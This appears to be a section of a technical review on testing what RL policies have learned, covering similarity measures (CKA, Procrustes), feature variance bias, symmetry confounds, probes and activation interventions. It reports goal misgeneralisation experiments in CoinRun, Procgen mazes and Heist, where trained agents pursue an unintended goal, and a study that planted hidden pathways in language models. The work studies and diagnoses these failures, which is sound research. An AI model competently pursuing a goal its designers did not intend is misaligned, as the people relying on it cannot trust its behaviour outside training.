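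The Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what difference remains. If both matrices have centred columns and a Frobenius norm of 1, the squared distance is

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. It ranges from 0 to 2.

CKA missed the deletions because it squares the variance along each direction, so the directions with the most variance dominate the score. In the constructed layer $(3c, g_x, g_y)$, deleting both goal coordinates leaves a CKA of $9/\sqrt{83}$, or 0.99, with the original layer over all eight states, although no readout can then do better than guessing. Deleting only the colour coordinate lowers CKA to $\sqrt{2/83}$, or 0.16, although the colour-blind readout still works as well as before.

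The Procrustes distance only partly solves this problem. Its squared value is 0.19 after deleting the goal coordinates and 1.15 after deleting the colour, so deleting the colour still looks much worse even though it is harmless. Outliers also affect the distance. If one state of average length among 1,001 moves very far away, the squared distance approaches 1.94, close to the maximum of 2.

### Can a score predict failure on unfamiliar data?

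Ding and colleagues also tested whether a network's distance from the best-performing network predicts how much worse it does on unfamiliar data. In one test, they used 100 copies of BERT trained on the same language task with different random seeds. The copies had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs designed to defeat a shortcut based on shared words. Ding and colleagues computed the distances using only ordinary sentences. The rank correlation between distance and lost accuracy was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA.

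This is encouraging for predicting a generalisation gap from activations in familiar conditions. But in a harder test that also varied the seed for the model's initial training, no correlation exceeded 0.25. For image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures, the correlations were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. Even a strong correlation would not identify the feature that causes the failures.

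The ranking of the measures changes with the test. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that deleted units from image classifiers, where Procrustes and CKA followed the change in function more closely than measures based on canonical correlation did.

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) benchmark 24 similarity measures with six tests. In one test, which is close to the question about background colour, they add an artificial feature to the training data that can reveal the correct label. The feature always matches the label for one group of networks, matches it in a fixed share of examples for other groups, and is random for the last group. They then record activations on test data where the feature is random. Under a good measure, networks from the same group should be more similar than networks from different groups.

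The design checks whether a score can separate networks that rely on a shortcut from networks that do not. It assumes that different training data produce different representations, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that such an assumption needs clear justification. The test also compares separate classifiers, so passing it would not show that the score works for comparing one policy's representations on two backgrounds.

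### Simple features take up more of the variance

In the constructed layer, the colour coordinate was deliberately made three times as large as the goal coordinates. Trained networks can develop a similar imbalance even when they compute both features perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to compute two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network computed both without error on lists outside its training data.

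*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. Projected onto the two directions of greatest variance, the activations formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible influence on the plot.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, since teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spread the feature's variance over different directions. The gap disappeared when the researchers both taught the hard feature first and counted the variance due to any pattern in the feature's four entries. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in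 50%.

A background colour is simple in this sense, because a network can read it from almost any pixel. The direction from the agent to the goal depends on the positions of two objects, so it is probably harder to compute. In one of the image experiments, networks had to report the properties of one object and whether two others matched. In the final pooling layer, which summarises the image before the last steps, the properties accounted for more of the variance than the matches did.

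However, the dominant feature can vary with the network's design and the number of objects in the picture. Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, whose connections can skip layers, represented shape most strongly, although they too learned colour first. With three objects in the picture, both designs represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Researchers therefore need to measure the imbalance in the policy they are studying.

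### Why colour can dominate the matrix when the goal matters as much

Suppose a policy's last hidden layer varies with two equally common colours and two equally common goal locations. Colour explains 50% of the variance, goal location explains 5%, and the rest is unrelated to either. All states are equally far from the average. Pairs of states that share only the colour then have an average cosine of 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, and pairs that share only the goal location average −0.45, so the similarity matrix shows strong grouping by colour.

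Variance is a squared quantity, so the colour coordinate is about 3.2 times as large as the goal coordinate. If the readout's weight on the goal is 3.2 times its weight on the colour, both features shift its output equally. If the goal's weight is ten times the colour's, the goal shifts the output about three times as much as the colour does. As with the two readouts in the worked case, the similarity matrix is the same for all these weights.

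Lampinen and colleagues confirmed with an intervention that a feature can be fully functional even if it accounts for little of the variance in the activations. They calculated the difference between the average activations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This let them reverse all the network's answers about the hard feature without changing any about the easy one, and vice versa. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller change in the activations.

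The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. Networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to one another than to networks trained only on easy features, and cosine distances gave much the same result. Likewise, two policies that both represent the background strongly could look similar even if only one has learned to find the goal.

High-variance features can still have more influence on what a readout learns. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were reliable, the classifiers depended mostly on the easy one. A policy's readout may likewise depend mostly on colour if colour and goal both predict the best action in its training data. Strong grouping by colour is therefore a reason to suspect that the policy uses colour, and to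 test whether it does.

Rescaling every direction to equal variance would stop colour from dominating, but it would also amplify noise. In the network with two outputs, for example, all but two directions in the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its answers. Interventions on the activations give stronger evidence, but Lampinen and colleagues (2025) describe two limits. Researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with variance-based methods, so they may never test the weaker ones. A large intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of another, making it seem to play no part. Lampinen and colleagues recommend studying behaviour across many systematically varied conditions to reveal actions that the known features do not explain.

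### Symmetric stimuli

The earlier cases changed the activations directly or gave one feature more variance than another. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two networks can have different similarity matrices just because the inputs are symmetric.

The simplest example has four units that represent a direction, such as the direction to a goal. The units' preferred directions are 90° apart, starting at an angle $\varphi$. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the actual one, or zero if that cosine is negative. If all directions are equally common, nothing favours one value of $\varphi$ over another. A linear readout adjusted for $\varphi$ recovers the direction perfectly in every case.

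For goals to the right, above, to the left and below, in that order, the dot products between activations are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & r & 0 & r \\ r & 1 & r & 0 \\ 0 & r & 1 & r \\ r & 0 & r & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \sin\varphi\cos\varphi$$

At $\varphi = 0$, each goal activates its own unit and $r$ is 0. At $\varphi = 45°$, each goal activates two units equally and $r$ is 0.5. CKA between these two codes is 0.82, even though both specify the direction exactly. Rotating the activation vectors would leave CKA unchanged, but turning the units' preferred directions does not rotate those vectors, because each unit sets negative values to zero. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the complete similarity matrix stays the same only if the symmetry acts on the activations as a rotation or reflection.

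The two codes are equivalent only for tasks that respect the symmetry. If the policy must tell whether the goal lies on the horizontal or the vertical axis, a linear readout can do this at $\varphi = 0$ but not at 45°, because at 45° the activations for right and left add up to the same vector as those for above and below. In this task, the difference between the matrices reflects a real difference in what the readout can do.

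More units make the effect smaller. For the broad responses in this example, the cosine between two directions 90° apart varies with $\varphi$ by 0.5 with four units, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. But larger networks can still show the full effect. In networks with 15 hidden units, it returned when noisy training aligned the units into four groups, and also when a penalty on activity silenced all but four units.

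The effect also appears with images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated versions of one handwritten character. The CKA between two networks tended to be lower when their starting angles differed more, with a correlation of −0.91. The starting angle was not clearly related to reconstruction quality.

### Mirrored mazes and balanced goals

Researchers often balance goal locations or include mirror images of each maze so that no direction predicts the right action. This removes one source of spurious correlation, but it also creates symmetry that can confound comparisons between networks. For example, in an open plane with goals in every direction, two equally capable policies might get a low CKA because they differ in their starting angle.

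A grid with four moves has fewer symmetries, only quarter turns and reflections, but these can still make CKA misleadingly low. Suppose the goals are at the four corners of a square around the agent, and one trained network represents them as $(2g_x, g_y)$ and another as $(g_x, 2g_y)$. The first represents horizontal position more strongly, and the second vertical position. A reflection across the diagonal turns one representation into the other, so a set of mazes that includes each maze and its reflection equally often gives no reason to prefer either. CKA between them is only $8/17$, or about 0.47, although both contain the full goal location.

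In this case, pairing each state in one network with its mirror image in the other raises CKA to 1. A researcher can try every known symmetry and keep the highest score, as long as they run the same search when computing the permutation null. This search is harder with continuous symmetries and impossible with unknown ones. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that a measure unaffected by such symmetries generally requires knowledge of the stimulus space, and they know of no general solution without it.

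Comparing one policy on two backgrounds is safer, because the same units usually represent the goal on both, with the same preferred directions. The confound can still occur if the network learned separate groups of units for blue and red backgrounds. One group's starting angle could then be 0° and the other's 45°, which would give a CKA of 0.82 across backgrounds even if the readout produced the same moves on both.

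Training the same method several times with different seeds gives a useful baseline for comparing policies. If these runs differ from each other, as measured by the similarity scores, as much as a policy that generalises differs from one that fails, the scores give no evidence that the two policies represent the task differently. This baseline requires many training runs, and it measures the variation between seeds but does not remove it.

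## Colour and shape in maze agents: behaviour tests and interventions

A researcher can test whether a policy relies on a feature without computing a similarity score. If two features always occurred together in training, the researcher can separate them at test time and count how often the agent follows each one. The researcher can also change an activation and see whether the agent's action changes. Both methods have been used on agents that solve mazes.

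### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. It can stop doing anything sensible, which is a capability failure, or it can still act competently but pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which is goal misgeneralisation. They showed goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun by training an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still got through the level but usually ran past the coin to the end.

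Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. The first, $p_{agt}(\tau)$, is the probability of that path averaged over agents that each optimise some reward. The second, $p_{dev}(\tau)$, is its probability averaged over policies that optimise nothing. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the return in the new environment is low and, on average over the policy's paths,

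$$p_{agt}(\tau) > p_{dev}(\tau)$$

A generalisation gap alone cannot separate the two failures, because the return is low in both.

More varied training data reduced the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins placed throughout the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. These results support the claim that the fixed coin position caused the failure, and the experiments required no access to hidden activations.

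### A yellow gem or a red line

To test colour against shape, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in Procgen mazes to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random location. They then gave it mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way.

Colour and shape predicted the reward equally well in training, so neither was irrelevant in the way a background colour is. Only the designers' intention makes one of them the wrong feature to follow. The result shows only that colour outweighed shape in this choice, and shape may still have had some influence.

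The follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, identified a flaw in the test. Procgen draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%. The agent may therefore have gone to the gem in many trials because it could not see the line.

### Detection through one colour channel

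The follow-up removed this flaw by using 5 × 5 mazes and redrawing the objects in pure colours, so that both stayed visible. The first agent trained this way still preferred the yellow gem. The researchers then trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. Most experiments used 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes.

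The researchers tested each agent on the same 1,000 unseen mazes and recorded which object it reached first and how long it took, since a preference means little if the agent wanders. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent. An agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted reaching an object first in 80% of episodes as a full preference.

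Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several competent ones had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, so the new colour had apparently turned a preference for colour into a preference for shape.

The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, the red, green and blue colour channels, and yellow is full brightness in red and green. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

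| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that learned to find the goal through the green channel alone cannot see the red line, so it heads for the gem without needing to distinguish yellow from green. The red and green channels work equally well in training, so an agent's choice between them is arbitrary and can change with the seed. When the researchers gave agents a choice between a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly.

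If this explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to, but the first preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the second, less than the researchers had expected.

Detection through a colour channel does not fully explain some results. A yellow gem is as bright in the green channel as a green line, so detection through that channel would not make an agent prefer the line. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, where only one channel shows the goal, and expected no goal misgeneralisation. Given a yellow line and a red gem, these agents again split roughly evenly. Both objects are fully bright in the red channel, so the agents' choices must have depended on shape or on the yellow line's additional green. The researchers do not explain this result.

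Two policies trained by the same procedure with different seeds can earn the same return in training and follow different features afterwards. Some behaviours are also rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A similarity matrix from a single policy therefore may not apply to another policy trained in the same way.

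### Shape over colour in 276 pairs

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested maze agents on a much wider range of choices. They trained 298 agents in 8 × 8 mazes, each on one goal object or on two in succession. Some mazes also contained a distracting object. Each goal had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). For the test, Brown and Young added green and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

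They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Each object gets a score $V$, and the probability that the agent reaches object A before object B is

$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. Training did not require the choices to be this consistent, since it did not include most of these pairs.

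To measure the influence of a feature, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that had it. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour did. They also fitted a model of how training on a feature raises the value of other objects with that feature. The strengths below are for the features that occurred in training goals:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
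| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The diamond is a weaker feature than red or blue, and this affected individual agents' preferences. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Earlier training also affected the agents' preferences, so the last training task alone is not enough to predict which feature a policy will follow. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. When the first goal was a red diamond, training on the red cross mainly strengthened the preference for red, and the agent valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start.

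### Why the two findings differ

In Brown and Young's mazes, red, green and blue each use a single colour channel. In the earlier mazes, yellow shared one channel with red and another with green, so an apparent preference for colour or shape could have come from this overlap.

The visibility of the objects probably contributed too. Brown and Young drew each cell at 16 × 16 pixels, whereas objects in the largest of the original mazes took up one to four pixels, if they were visible at all. But low visibility can't be the whole explanation, because most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line in the follow-up's 5 × 5 mazes, where cells were about 13 pixels wide.

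The earlier agents also used a different network, IMPALA, which has 15 convolutional layers, while Brown and Young's network has three. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the known tendencies of convolutional networks, but IMPALA is convolutional too. The particular shapes may matter more, since a cross was about two and a half times as strong as a diamond. A line and a gem might simply be hard to tell apart.

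Brown and Young also used only one seed for each training sequence, although the many similar sequences partly make up for this. No published experiment varies these differences one at a time, so neither finding yet supports a general rule that agents follow colour or that they follow shape.

### What probes and interventions test

Behaviour tests show which feature an agent follows, but not where in the network the dependence arises. A linear probe tests whether a layer's hidden activations $h$ contain a feature. To distinguish two colours, the probe might predict blue if $w \cdot h + b$ is positive and red otherwise. Its parameters $w$ and $b$ are fitted on one set of states and tested on another.

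A probe that predicts a feature from a network's activations may be computing much of that feature itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes to predict where an agent playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, will move and where the boxes will go. As a check, it also trains probes on the raw observation. If probes do much better with activations than with the observation, the network has probably computed something useful. Probes on the raw image would usually predict background colour almost perfectly, so predicting it from activations is only weak evidence about what the policy has learned.

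An intervention replaces $h$ with an altered vector $h'$ and lets the rest of the network compute the action. If the action changes, the later layers are sensitive to that alteration. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) edits activations so that a probe's prediction changes, then counts how often the agent's action changes to match. A probe with perfect accuracy can fail this test if the policy never uses the information the probe decodes.

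### Channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, intervened on another of the policies that Langosco and colleagues had trained. This policy was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues studied this choice in 5,000 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They could predict the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

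Changing the input can also help show whether a policy is heading for the corner or following a simpler rule. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from a maze and found that the policy still moved up with a probability above 80%, but this could have been a general tendency to move up. In a second maze, where the route to the corner went left, the policy moved left with a probability of 96%. Each result comes from a single maze, so they illustrate the method but are only limited evidence that the policy heads for the corner.

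A convolutional layer produces many grids of activations, called channels (unrelated to the colour channels of the image). Mini and colleagues inspected 128 channels about halfway through the network by eye and found 11 with high activations at the location of the cheese. To test whether the policy used these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

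The 11% is a baseline for the intervention. It includes the effects of other differences between two mazes, such as the walls, and it shows that the 11 channels affect the action through more than the location of the cheese.

Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5 often drew the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Raising an activation in all 11 channels worked slightly better. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability per step of following the path to the chosen square rose from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

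### Channel 121 and the direction "up"

Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer of this policy shows more directly how the agent ends up in the wrong place. It stands out in a comparison of two mazes that differ by a single wall. Its activations sum to 36.7 in the maze where the path to the cheese leads up, and to 1.9 in the maze where the path leads right.

In mazes like those used in training, a sum above 30 means that the cheese is almost certainly upward. This is no longer true in new mazes that place the cheese differently, but the agent still moves up in about 95% of cases with such a high sum. Channel 73 behaves the same way for moves to the right. When its sum is above 30 in the new mazes, the agent goes right in 98% of cases, although the cheese is in that direction in only 33%.

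In training, the agent nearly always moves toward the cheese, so grouping states by the cheese's direction or by the agent's action gives much the same result. In the new mazes the two differ, and the activity of both channels still matches the action. The final layers therefore seem to work as they did in training, while the convolutional layers before them supply the wrong direction.

Setting channel 121 to zero directly tests its effect on behaviour. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the altered policy found the cheese in 52% of cases and the original in 40%. Only the altered policy found it in 15.7% of the mazes, and only the original did in 3.5%. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the agent up, but weaker evidence that it causes the misgeneralisation. Moving up rarely helps when the cheese is at the bottom, so any change that made "up" less likely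 might have raised the success rate. Lowering the probability of "up" at the output by the same amount would be a useful control.

### Swapping the target along a fixed path

Changing the target usually changes the agent's route and therefore what it sees. An experiment with Heist, another Procgen game, avoids this through parallel rollouts. In Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The experiment records one path through a T-shaped maze and renders every step four times, once with each key and once with the gem at the target location. The four images at each step are paired states that differ only in the object.

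Many channels responded to all four objects but had a different average activation for each. Along the path, these averages rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in one convolutional layer and 0.931 in a later one. Correlation, like CKA, ignores a constant shift, so it is high here even though the average activations differ between objects. Some of the correlation must also come from the shared path, because most of each image is the same in all four versions.

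Linear probes identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy in the third of four convolutional layers tested. In the network's last layer, probes for the target and for the direction of movement performed at chance. The agent nevertheless navigates well, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is missing.

If the level of activation encodes the target, adding the same number to every activation in a layer might redirect the agent. The test used a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. Without the intervention, the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials, although it no longer needed to, since there were no locks.

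| Layer | Number added to every activation | Most notable result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key first in 93% of trials |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key first in 94% |
| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key first in 52% |
| Early convolutional layer | +0.3 | Red key first in 75% |

For the same inputs, the layer's activations before and after such an offset have a CKA of exactly 1. The offset changed the agent's target in most trials, even though similarity scores at that layer cannot detect it.

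The recordings suggest why a positive offset leads to the green key. Activations are strongly negative at the start of a game and rise as the agent collects objects. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. A positive offset therefore makes the activations resemble those of a later stage, when the blue key is gone. This does not explain why a negative offset leads to the red key, or why the red key needs a negative offset in one layer and a positive one in another.

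A more targeted intervention zeroed the activations in three arms of the maze, and the agent then always went to the fourth. When the objects changed places, it still avoided the arms with zeroed activations. These activations evidently mark places worth visiting more than they identify particular objects.

### Combining similarity scores with swaps and interventions

A test of background colour could begin with an input swap, in which the researcher renders each situation on two backgrounds and compares the action probabilities. A change of appearance can affect the return only if it changes these probabilities. Swapping the goal on a fixed background shows how large an effect a relevant feature has.

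Similarity scores and probes can then suggest where to intervene. If states group by colour in a layer, the difference between the average activations on the two backgrounds gives a candidate direction $v$, scaled to length 1. Let $h_{new}$ be the activations on a new background and $h_{train}$ those for the paired state on a training background. The intervention

$$h' = h_{new} + v\,v^{\top}(h_{train} - h_{new})$$

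replaces only the component along $v$. If $v$ also carries information about the goal, the intervention changes that too, which is why the two states must be paired.

The input swap and the intervention can disagree, and the way they disagree is informative:

| Action changes when the image colour is swapped | Action changes when the component along $v$ is swapped | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
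| Yes | Yes | The policy uses colour, at least partly through $v$ |
| Yes | No | The effect of colour runs through other directions |
| No | Yes | The intervention has an effect that a real change of colour does not |
| No | No | No sign that the policy uses the tested colours |

To test whether colour causes the generalisation gap, the researcher would apply the intervention at every step of each episode on the new background and measure how much of the lost return it recovers. Shifting the activations equally far in a random direction would show whether any disturbance of that size helps. Swapping components between states on the same background gives a baseline like the 11% in the cheese experiment. The intervention should also leave the return on training backgrounds unchanged.

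### When an intervention gives the right answer for the wrong reason

An intervention can produce activations that no real input would cause. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that this can happen even when every value comes from a natural activation. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin, so that $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The researchers also found that three common intervention methods produced activations outside the natural distribution.

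Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. A hidden pathway may not matter to an engineer who only wants to steer a policy, but it invalidates a conclusion about how the policy normally works.

The constructed layer with the colour-sensitive readout can illustrate the problem. Its colour coordinate is 3 on blue, −3 on red and 6 on yellow. Add a term that is zero for all three colours:

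$$r(h) = h_2 + 0.2\,h_1 + 5\max(0,\; 1 - |h_1|)$$

On yellow, the policy misses both goals on the left because the readout for them is 0.2. Setting the colour coordinate to 0, the average of blue and red, activates the additional term and raises the readout to 4. The policy still moves right, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that colour was not the cause, because an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. Using the blue value of 3 gives a readout of −0.4, and the policy reaches the goals.

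The same concern applies to the maze experiments to different degrees. Zero is a normal value for channel 121, but another channel in that layer ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero would take it far outside its normal range. In Heist, most successful single-channel edits required values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by hand for its effect in one maze. The concern applies less to their swaps between mazes because each group of activations comes from a real input, although its combination with the rest of the layer may still be new.

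Measuring how far an altered activation lies from natural ones does not reliably identify interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions. They switched the pathways off to find which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they scored each success by its distance from the nearest natural activation. The probability that a success through a planted pathway had a larger distance than a genuine one was 0.21 to 0.46, depending on the model and type of pathway, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

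Liu and Chen's own test restricts each unit in later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. This separated the two kinds of success well, with values of 0.82 to 1.00, when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the values fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Projecting the activations onto nearby natural ones helped in only some of these cases.

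Searching for an effective intervention makes the problem worse. On the same task, Liu and Chen used an optimiser to find directions that changed the answer in models with planted pathways. When the successful directions pushed units out of range, between 81% and 100% of them depended mainly on those pathways. Trying many offsets and keeping the one that best redirects a maze agent is a small search of the same kind.

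Hidden pathways may be less common in unmodified networks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but that search excluded the directions most likely to hold the genuine signal. There seem to be no comparable figures for maze or robot policies.
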